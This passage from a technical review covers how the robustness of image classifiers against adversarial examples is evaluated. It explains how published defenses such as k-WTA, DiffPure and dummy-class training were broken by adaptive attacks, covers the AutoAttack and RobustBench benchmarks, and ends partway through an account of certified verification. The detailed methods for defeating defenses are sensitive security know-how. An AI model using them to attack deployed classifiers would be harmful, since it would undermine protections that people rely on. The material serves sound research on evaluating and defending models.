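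Detectors often fail against an attack that makes the network's internal features for an image resemble those of another image. *The Odds Are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift more than they would for a normal image. Examples made with PGD stand out because the network is unusually confident about them. The Carlini and Wagner attack makes the smallest change that works, so its examples lie unusually close to the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer.

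Tramèr and colleagues avoided both giveaways by taking an unaltered image xₜ from another class and searching within the budget for an x′ that minimizes

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

where z is the vector of logits. If xₜ shows a truck, the altered cat picture still looks like a cat but produces nearly the same logits as that ordinary truck picture. A detector that computes its statistics from the logits then has little left to notice.

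The designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. The imitation attack always fooled the classifier, and the version of the detector with a single noise source caught 17% of the examples. Averaging over the noise with EOT reduced that to zero. The designers had also tried EOT, but with the usual PGD loss, and it had little effect.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The designers of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) masked gradients on purpose. Each layer of an ordinary network passes its outputs through an activation function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps only the k largest outputs of the layer:

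φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

For a layer with N outputs, k is γN rounded down, where γ is a fixed fraction. At γ = 0.1, a layer with 640 outputs keeps 64.

If a layer has outputs (3.0, 2.9, 0.4) and k = 1, the function returns (3.0, 0, 0). If a small change to the image raises the second output by 0.2, the function returns (0, 3.1, 0), and the next layer receives a completely different input. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect this jump, because the function sets the second output to zero there and its derivative is zero.

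On CIFAR-10, the designers reported accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 of 13.1% with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They tested the defense with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because even the best attacks of that kind typically succeed less than half the time, and noted that the designers had not tried any attack that queries the defended network directly.

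They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Within a change of 0.1%, the gap repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped. A gradient therefore describes only the plateau the image is on, and an attack has to compare the gap at points farther apart to find which direction reduces it.

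Their hypothesis was that an attack would work if it estimated the slope over a wider region. At each step they drew random perturbations δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 8/255, used each one with both signs, and computed

g(x) = (2 / σM) · Σ [ ∇ₓ L(f(x + δ), y) + ∇ₓ L(f(x − δ), y) ]

The sum runs over M/2 draws, with M = 20,000. As printed, the formula averages gradients, but the surrounding text describes a black-box attack that estimates the slope from differences in the model's outputs. Those differences would also reflect the jumps between plateaus.

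After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the k-WTA network with standard training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training but no k-WTA, so adding k-WTA had made it less robust. The attack took a lot of computation, using two million perturbed copies of each image if it ran all 100 steps.

### Diffusion-based purification

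The best-documented recent case began in 2022. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification, in a defense they called DiffPure. It first adds random noise ε to the input x:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

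The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Increasing the time t* adds more noise and shrinks α. Too little noise leaves the adversarial perturbation intact, while too much wipes out the object in the image.

Nie and colleagues accepted that they needed an adaptive attack with gradients through the whole defense. Storing every denoising step for the backward pass takes a lot of memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. Under AutoAttack and EOT with these gradients, two classifiers kept accuracies of 70.64% and 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about five points better than the best adversarially trained networks that used no extra data. Each figure came from 512 test images.

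They also tried BPDA with EOT, a common test for earlier purifiers, and the first classifier kept 81.40%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA is weak here because it approximates the purifier with the identity function. That approximation suits blurring and JPEG compression, which return nearly the image they receive, but not a diffusion purifier, which noticeably changes even clean images.

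In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim questioned the adjoint gradients because these depend on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Later that year, *DiffAttack* (2023) reported an attack that reduced the two accuracies to 46.88% and 45.31%. *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.83% using PGD with full gradients and many EOT samples. Both attacks produced results about 25 points below the original claim.

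DiffPure also draws new noise every time, so it may classify an image correctly once and wrongly the next. An image that fails on 10% of draws will usually pass a single test, but it has only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single test therefore understates the risk when an adversary can resubmit the same image.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, whose latest revision dates from February 2026, then found errors in the gradient code of the earlier re-evaluations. In some implementations, rounding could make the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. With corrected gradients and AutoAttack, they obtained these accuracies for DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images:

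| Rule for counting an image as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One purification, classified correctly | 48.05% |
| Ten purifications, majority correct | 39.45% |
| Ten purifications, all correct | 17.19% |

The single-purification figure is no lower than the figures from 2023 and 2024. The 17.19% reflects both the stricter rule and the better gradients, since Wang and colleagues had measured 36.91% under the same rule with a full-gradient attack. The right rule depends on the application, since a login system can block someone after ten attempts but a spammer can keep trying. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how to treat randomness as still under debate. DiffPure's robustness is far below the original claim under all three rules.

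BPDA again gave a misleading result in these tests. Under majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 72.27% against BPDA, almost 33 points higher than against the attack with exact gradients.

A later purifier, MimicDiffusion, did much worse. It builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Computing gradients through that guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default, so according to Kassis and colleagues the designers' attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. The designers had reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purifications, and the classifier was right on all 128 for only 2.73% of images.

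*TARO* (2026), from May, reports 88.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget, measured with 20 attack steps and an approximate gradient through the purifier. Kassis and colleagues had found that such approximations weaken attacks, so the true figure could be much lower. Limited memory is also becoming a weaker reason to approximate, because *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), from the same month, describes a way to compute exact gradients with memory use that does not grow with the number of purification steps.

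### Skill and the lack of a stopping point

If a robustness claim depends on the skill of whoever attacked the defense, readers can't easily tell a strong defense from a weak attacker. One of the thirteen defenses shows how much the attack's implementation matters. Yang and colleagues had built a detector for speech recognition that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the full transcript. Their own attack on it used almost exactly the loss that Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen, but the attack often failed, even with no limit on distortion. An attack without that limit should always succeed eventually, so something was wrong with the attack. Tramèr and colleagues implemented it as Yang and colleagues had described, taking some care over how to set the target for the partial transcript, and it succeeded on every recording.

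Critics make mistakes too, as the erratum on stochastic activation pruning and the faulty diffusion gradients show. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common errors but called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defenses to pass every item.

Tramèr and colleagues concede that an evaluation without a proof is always empirical, but they explain why they stopped attacking the class detectors of Yin and colleagues. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Maximizing a detector's score with no limit on the perturbation produced recognizable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust models. Their attacks were also simple, which left less room for bugs. Doubling the number of PGD steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

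These are good reasons, but they don't rule out a better attack. The last one shows only that this attack had little more to find. Against the diverse ensemble, PGD also stopped improving after 250 steps, and a different method then succeeded on the images where PGD had failed. A claim becomes more credible when the defense survives attacks by several skilled outsiders who try different ideas, as the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues have. Such testing takes years, so a newly published defense can't have been through it.

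Tailored attacks also make defenses hard to compare. A defense with 55% accuracy under a careless attack may be weaker than one with 45% under a careful attack. Carlini complained in 2018 that papers routinely compared a new defense's score against fixed attacks with an older defense's score against adaptive ones. The problem remains in work on purification. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses and cites evidence that PGD with EOT is stronger. It still reports results under AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that readers can compare them with adversarial training.

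## The view that a standard set of attacks makes claims comparable

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed AutoAttack as a common test for comparing defenses. They offered it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. By 2020 so many defenses had failed that Croce and Hein thought it very hard to judge a new one without independent testing. Carlini and colleagues had published their checklist a year earlier, but even groups that tried to follow it produced poor evaluations. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defense. When designers choose the attack, the step size and the number of steps, a high score may reflect those choices more than the network's robustness.

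### DeepSec, an early attempt

A common test is useful only if it measures the right thing, and the earlier DEEPSEC platform did not. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented it in *DEEPSEC* as software for comparing attacks and defenses. The project's website, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defenses. The researchers concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective.

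Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, called DeepSec's results fundamentally flawed. DeepSec had created its adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. That measures whether the examples transfer between networks, but an adversary with white-box access would attack the defended network directly.

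DeepSec also scored each defense by its average result over all attacks, across different norms. Carlini pointed out that a score of 60% then means an adversary fails 60% of the time if they choose L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%, then pick a random attack for that norm. No real adversary behaves like this. On CIFAR-10, the defense with the highest average was a variant of adversarial training that had proved less robust under earlier attacks than the method of Mądry and colleagues.

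The comparison of attacks had a similar fault, because DeepSec tested each defense only on examples that had fooled the undefended network. One attack had a success rate of 39% against adversarial training, while a stronger, iterative version had only 16.3%. But the first rate came from 134 examples and the second from 1,000, so the weaker attack had fooled the defended network about 52 times and the stronger one 163 times.

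Carlini checked DeepSec's code for four attacks and one defense and found a significant flaw in each. DeepSec reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, while his version succeeded on 66% against the same network. When he ran DeepSec's version 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, which means many of the published differences between attacks could have been due to chance. Some budgets were too large to be meaningful, since an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an adversary turn any image solid gray. DeepSec also reported that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, although the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does.

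DeepSec's developers replied on GitHub to Carlini's *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but argued that users also care about "statistical security". They wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither withstands every attack. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy already distinguishes degrees of security, since the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and PixelDefend keeps 9%.

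In reply to Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), which concerned the replayed examples, the developers said that their paper had stated at the start that its setting was "non-adaptive". They added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. Carlini wanted the paper to repeat the non-adaptive restriction wherever it drew a general conclusion. A conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defenses work in the white-box setting.

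In the thread *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), Carlini and DeepSec's developers disagreed about what makes a comparison of defenses fair. DeepSec's version of adversarial training mixed clean images into the training loss, used a smaller network than Mądry and colleagues recommend, and ran for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. The developers admitted that the mixing was careless and promised to correct it. They defended the other choices, arguing that giving one defense a larger network or longer training would be unfair to the others. Mądry, who joined the thread, largely sided with Carlini. He accepted that defenses could be compared using a fixed network and training time, but only if the other settings were retuned to match, and he warned against drawing broad conclusions from a setup that could severely weaken one defense. *Improving Deep Learning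 Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) also found that DeepSec's PGD and adversarial training differ from the originals.

The developers were right that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, which is the best argument for a standard test. But such a test has to attack each defended network directly and score every image by its worst result across the attacks, as AutoAttack does.

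### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack begins with two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its own step size. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD with a fixed step usually stops improving after a few iterations, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong. APGD takes large steps at first to explore the permitted region and smaller ones later to search around the best point it has found.

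The step size starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After APGD halves its step size, it resumes from the point with the highest loss found so far. For example, at ε = 8/255 the first steps have size 16/255. If only 14 of the first 22 steps (64%) raise the loss, APGD returns to its best point and continues with steps of 8/255. Each update also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction abruptly.

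Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where PGD with a fixed step size of 2ε worked best.

One version of APGD in the suite maximizes cross-entropy, which large logits can make useless, as they did with defensive distillation. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

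DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If a defense multiplies all its logits by 100, the loss is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. The factor cancels, so the loss and its gradient stay the same, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either, because the loss depends only on differences between logits.

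The loss is positive only when the network is wrong. The denominator also steers the search toward a change of answer. If the correct class has a logit of 5, wrong-class logits of 4 and 1 give a loss of −0.25, while 4 and 3 give −0.5. Because the attack maximizes the loss, it favors points where one wrong class has a logit close to that of the correct class and the others have much lower logits.

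AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and runs it against nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. For a target class t, the loss is

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − ½(z_π₃ + z_π₄) )

The targeted loss needs a different denominator from the untargeted loss. With the same denominator, it would equal −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, so the gradient would be zero there and couldn't guide the attack.

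The third attack, fast adaptive boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. It follows gradients of the logits, so it doesn't depend on a loss function that a defense may have flattened.

Square Attack, the last of the four, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, queries the network for its class scores, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

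Three of the four attacks each fail badly on at least one network. In Croce and Hein's study, APGD with cross-entropy trailed the best of the four by up to 89 percentage points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable, always less than 12 points behind. The table gives robust accuracy for four networks from the study, three on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255 and one on MNIST with a limit of 0.3.

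| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Mądry and colleagues (MNIST) | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

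The first network had very large logits, and almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant alone made ordinary PGD much more effective. On MNIST, the attack that doesn't use gradients did best.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without randomness. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The two figures for the exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that took far more computation. AutoAttack used the same settings every time, so the networks' designers could have made nearly all these corrections themselves without inventing an attack.

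### RobustBench and its entry conditions

Croce, Hein and others then built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had collected robustness claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but too few did. Croce and colleagues therefore run AutoAttack on the submitted networks themselves. Designers must publish a paper describing their method and supply the network's weights. The team can temporarily list a network based on its designers' own AutoAttack results, but marks it as unverified.

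The leaderboard accepts only networks that meet three conditions:

- **Usable gradients.** The gradient with respect to the input must generally not be zero. Attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA requires someone to choose a suitable replacement for each defense.
- **No randomness.** The network must always give the same answer to the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, EOT doesn't always fix this, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition when answers vary.
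- **No optimization loop at test time.** The network must not solve a search problem before it answers, because computing gradients through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

The leaderboard excludes many of the defenses whose claims have been hardest to check. Thermometer encoding fails the gradient condition, DiffPure uses randomness, and Defense-GAN searches for the closest image its generator can produce. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they would rather publish reliable figures for fewer defenses, and they promise to drop a condition once a standard test works for the defenses it excludes. For now, their approach does little to resolve disputes like the one over DiffPure.

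AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of networks that meet all three conditions, so it includes a warning. Square Attack uses less information about the network than the three gradient attacks do. If it still lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after they have run, misleading gradients are a likely reason, and the software recommends an adaptive attack. The team added this warning after testing a k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

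The leaderboard ranks networks by a separate column, the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Outsiders can submit results from their own attacks.

### The CIFAR-10 table

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench listed 98 defended networks at the 8/255 budget. Designers built three of the seven below by adding a component to a network already on the list.

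| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained (2021) | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
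| The same network with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

The leader, at 73.71%, uses the same basic method as the 2018 network at the bottom, but it is larger and its training included 300 million synthetic images. The gap of almost 30 points is good evidence of progress because both networks were tested with the same attacks and settings. The 2018 figure has also been very stable. The network's reported accuracy was 47.04% before AutoAttack, and when Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the best and second-best attacks on it differed by only 0.03 points.

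The added components look much worse in the last column than under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes values inside the network that are close to their average and replaces them with that average. This discards small variations that an adversary might exploit, but it also removes their gradients. With MeanSparse, the enlarged 2024 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest score of all. APGD with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's 73.71% without MeanSparse.

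Adding a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, seemed to raise the 2021 network's accuracy under attack by almost five points. But AutoAttack, combined with adversarial examples made with APGD on the original network and transferred to the modified one, reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the original's. In all three cases, the modified network ended up with a lower figure than the original. These figures are upper bounds, so the original networks may also be less robust than listed, but no evidence remains that the added components helped.

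RobustBench's automatic warning flags the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable but misses both MeanSparse entries, because the warning depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient attacks.

For 82 of the 98 defended networks, the best known accuracy is the same as the AutoAttack figure, and for another 11 it is at most 0.13 points lower. This agreement may mean that AutoAttack is accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, as Croce and colleagues believe, but the table doesn't show how many people have tried a tailored attack on each network and failed.

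### Defenses that happen to suit the test

When designers know the test in advance, they may build defenses that do well on it without being robust, even unintentionally. If they try many ideas and keep those that score well under AutoAttack, they will also keep any that only make AutoAttack miss adversarial examples that still exist.

Dummy-class defenses are a recent example. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted networks to lose less clean accuracy in adversarial training. They had found that up to 40% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 fooled networks whichever common training method was used. They suspected that requiring a network to put an image and its altered version in the same class is too strict.

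DUCAT gives every class a dummy twin, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. Training mainly steers clean images toward the original classes and adversarial examples toward the dummy classes, with the other class in each pair as an acceptable second choice. At test time, a separate step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". The designers kept this step outside the gradient computation and suggested that this makes real attacks harder. They also described AutoAttack as an "adaptive" attack, although it does not change with the defense.

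Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed why AutoAttack misses the weakness. Its losses reward any change that pushes the correct class's logit below another logit. Suppose a picture of a cat produces these logits before and after an attack:

| | Cat | Dog | Dummy cat | Dummy dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| After | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The attack has succeeded by the usual measure, because the "cat" logit is now 3 below the highest logit. But the highest logit is "dummy cat", which the network converts to "cat", so its answer is still correct. The attack has made the image harder to misclassify, since the higher of the two cat logits now leads "dog" by 4 instead of 3.

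For K original classes, with the twin of class y at position y + K, a real success requires

max(z_y, z_y₊K) − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y, i ≠ y + K} < 0

DAWA pushes down both logits at once. It adds the cross-entropy losses for the original class and its twin, after rescaling the logits to avoid rounding errors, with weights α and 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_y₊K)))

The constant c controls how sharply the attack's weighting shifts toward the larger logit. With c = 2, the logits after the failed attack above give α = 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.002, so nearly all the weight goes to lowering "dummy cat". When both logits are equal, the weight is split evenly. Yu and colleagues found that this gradual weighting worked better than switching abruptly to whichever logit was larger.

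On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, a network trained with the DUCAT defense kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another attack, DAWA, brought accuracy below AutoAttack's result after three steps and to 32.01% after 100. A longer version of DAWA with chosen targets reduced it to 29.52%. Accuracy for two other versions of the defense fell from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%.

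DUCAT has usable gradients, no randomness and no search at test time, so RobustBench's entry conditions would not exclude it. Yu and colleagues write that such defenses "strategically" exploit the weakness of the test. Wang and colleagues say instead that they were motivated by the loss of clean accuracy, and their paper does not show that they set out to fool AutoAttack. Whatever the motive, anyone who read how the defense converts its answers could have seen that the attack needed a different goal.

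Croce and colleagues expected defenses to adapt to AutoAttack, which is one reason they invite outside attacks and publish the best known accuracy. In their view, the standard suite gives every network a reasonably strong first test, and adaptive attacks correct the result where it overstates robustness. They say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack consistently does better with no settings to tune and a similar amount of computation.

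This division of labor is reasonable and fits what Tramèr and colleagues say about the need to study each defense, but it works only if someone does the second part. In the two years between the first version of the DUCAT paper and the attack that halved its robust accuracy, readers who took the AutoAttack score as final would have thought the defense much better than ordinary adversarial training. A high AutoAttack score from an unusual defense is mainly a reason to attack it more carefully.

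### Ranking the attacks

A standard test also needs a way to decide which attacks to include. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks much as RobustBench ranks defenses. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks, with images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack has the same limit on forward and backward passes, so none can rank higher just by running longer.

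For each attack on a network, AttackBench plots the network's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It also plots a curve that combines the best results of all the attacks at each budget. The closer an attack's own curve is to this combined curve, the higher its "optimality", up to 100%. AttackBench then ranks the attacks by their average optimality across networks. Because the combined curve includes only attacks in the collection, an attack that scores 100% could still miss some adversarial examples.

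APGD was one of the four attacks that did consistently well on both datasets, along with σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. This result supports Croce and Hein's choice of APGD for AutoAttack, at least for networks like those in the benchmark. It doesn't predict how well APGD will do against a defense with an unfamiliar mechanism, such as dummy classes.

The ranking also showed large differences between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib software library but only 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. Carlini had found a similar problem in DeepSec six years earlier. Robust accuracy figures for APGD in two papers may therefore come from attacks of very different strength, and they are comparable only if the attacks were run with equivalent code and the same settings.

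## The view that only a proof settles a claim

Verification researchers want to end the search for better attacks by proving that a network's answer on an image is robust. If such a proof, called a certificate, is correct, no later attack within the perturbation budget can change that answer.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of an attack missing an input that a network misclassifies. They ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts against a small digit classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. The network correctly classified even the most damaging version of an 8 that PGD found, but an exhaustive search found another version within the same budget that the network classified as a 2.

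A certificate applies to one network, one image and one perturbation budget. Critics who think small Lp perturbations are the wrong test therefore object to the range of perturbations it covers rather than to the proof.

### Exact verification

The most thorough method turns the adversary's search into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applied it to image classifiers made of linear layers and ReLUs (rectified linear units), the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The L∞ budget and the linear layers are already linear constraints, so only the ReLUs need special treatment.

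Let x be the input of a ReLU and y = max(x, 0) its output, and suppose x stays between l and u for all permitted images. If l is negative and u is positive, the program gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and these constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

Let l = −2 and u = 3. If a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u · a becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0, y must be 0, and y ≥ x then means x is at most 0. If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x. Since y ≥ x, y must equal x, and y ≥ 0 then means x is at least 0. So a indicates whether the ReLU is off or on, and y always equals the ReLU's output.

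The solver searches for a permitted image on which some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. If it finds one, that image is an adversarial example. If it proves that none exists, the original image has a certificate. A verifier is complete if it always reaches one of these two results, given enough time.

Verification can take a very long time, because n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Tjeng and colleagues reduced n by first computing lower and upper limits on each ReLU's input. If the lower limit is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if the upper limit is at most 0, it is always off. Either way, it needs no extra variable. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, about 121 per image stayed undecided at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image.

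This speed made it possible to compute exact robust accuracy on the whole MNIST test set and compare it with PGD's estimate. The four networks in the table have the same design, but each was trained with a different budget and tested with that same budget.

| Budget | Robust accuracy according to PGD | True robust accuracy | PGD's error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
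| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

The accuracy measured with PGD was nearly right at the smallest budget and almost ten points too high at the largest. PGD was much more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest change that could fool the network was close to the budget. The table doesn't show how far off attacks are in general, because these networks came from a training method meant for certification and a stronger attack might have done better than PGD. Still, measuring the error required an exact method.

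Exact verification soon becomes too slow. In a network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training, about 546 ReLUs per image stayed undecided. With a 20-minute limit per image, the solver certified 92.79% of images and found adversarial examples for 4.21%, leaving 3% unresolved.

### Interval bounds

Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they may fail to certify an image that is in fact robust. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron, layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, let μ be the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r half their widths. The outgoing intervals have

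midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Suppose a neuron has the inputs 0.5 and 0.4, the adversary can change each by 0.1, the weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is −0.5. Then

midpoint = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1

half-width = 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3

The neuron's value lies between −0.2 and 0.4, or between 0 and 0.4 after a ReLU. The limits are exact for this one neuron, since lowering the first input by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 gives −0.2.

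In later layers the intervals become too wide because they do not record how neurons depend on one another. For example, if the next layer subtracts one copy of this neuron's value from another, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4.

An image gets a certificate if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class. On ordinary networks the intervals are often too wide for this, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have narrower intervals. For each training image, they combined the correct class's lowest possible logit with the other classes' highest, and trained the network to classify both this worst case and the clean image correctly. They started with a budget of zero and raised it slowly to keep training stable. Computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as running the network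 twice.

They then checked the finished networks with a mixed-integer solver. It certified 91.95% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, up from 80.68% for the best earlier single network, and 32.04% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, up from 21.78%.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined interval bounds with CROWN, a slower method that gives tighter bounds. One of its CIFAR-10 networks is on the RobustBench leaderboard at the 8/255 budget, with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. No future attack within that budget can bring the network's accuracy below 32.24%, whereas the leaderboard's top entry, at 73.71%, has no such guarantee.

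The certified network, however, classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leader. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues does almost as well under AutoAttack, at 44.04%, as the certified network does with no attack. New attacks would have to cut the leader's robust accuracy by more than half before the certified network became the more robust of the two.

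### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify large networks without analyzing their layers. They take any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that f is most likely to give. Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

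R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

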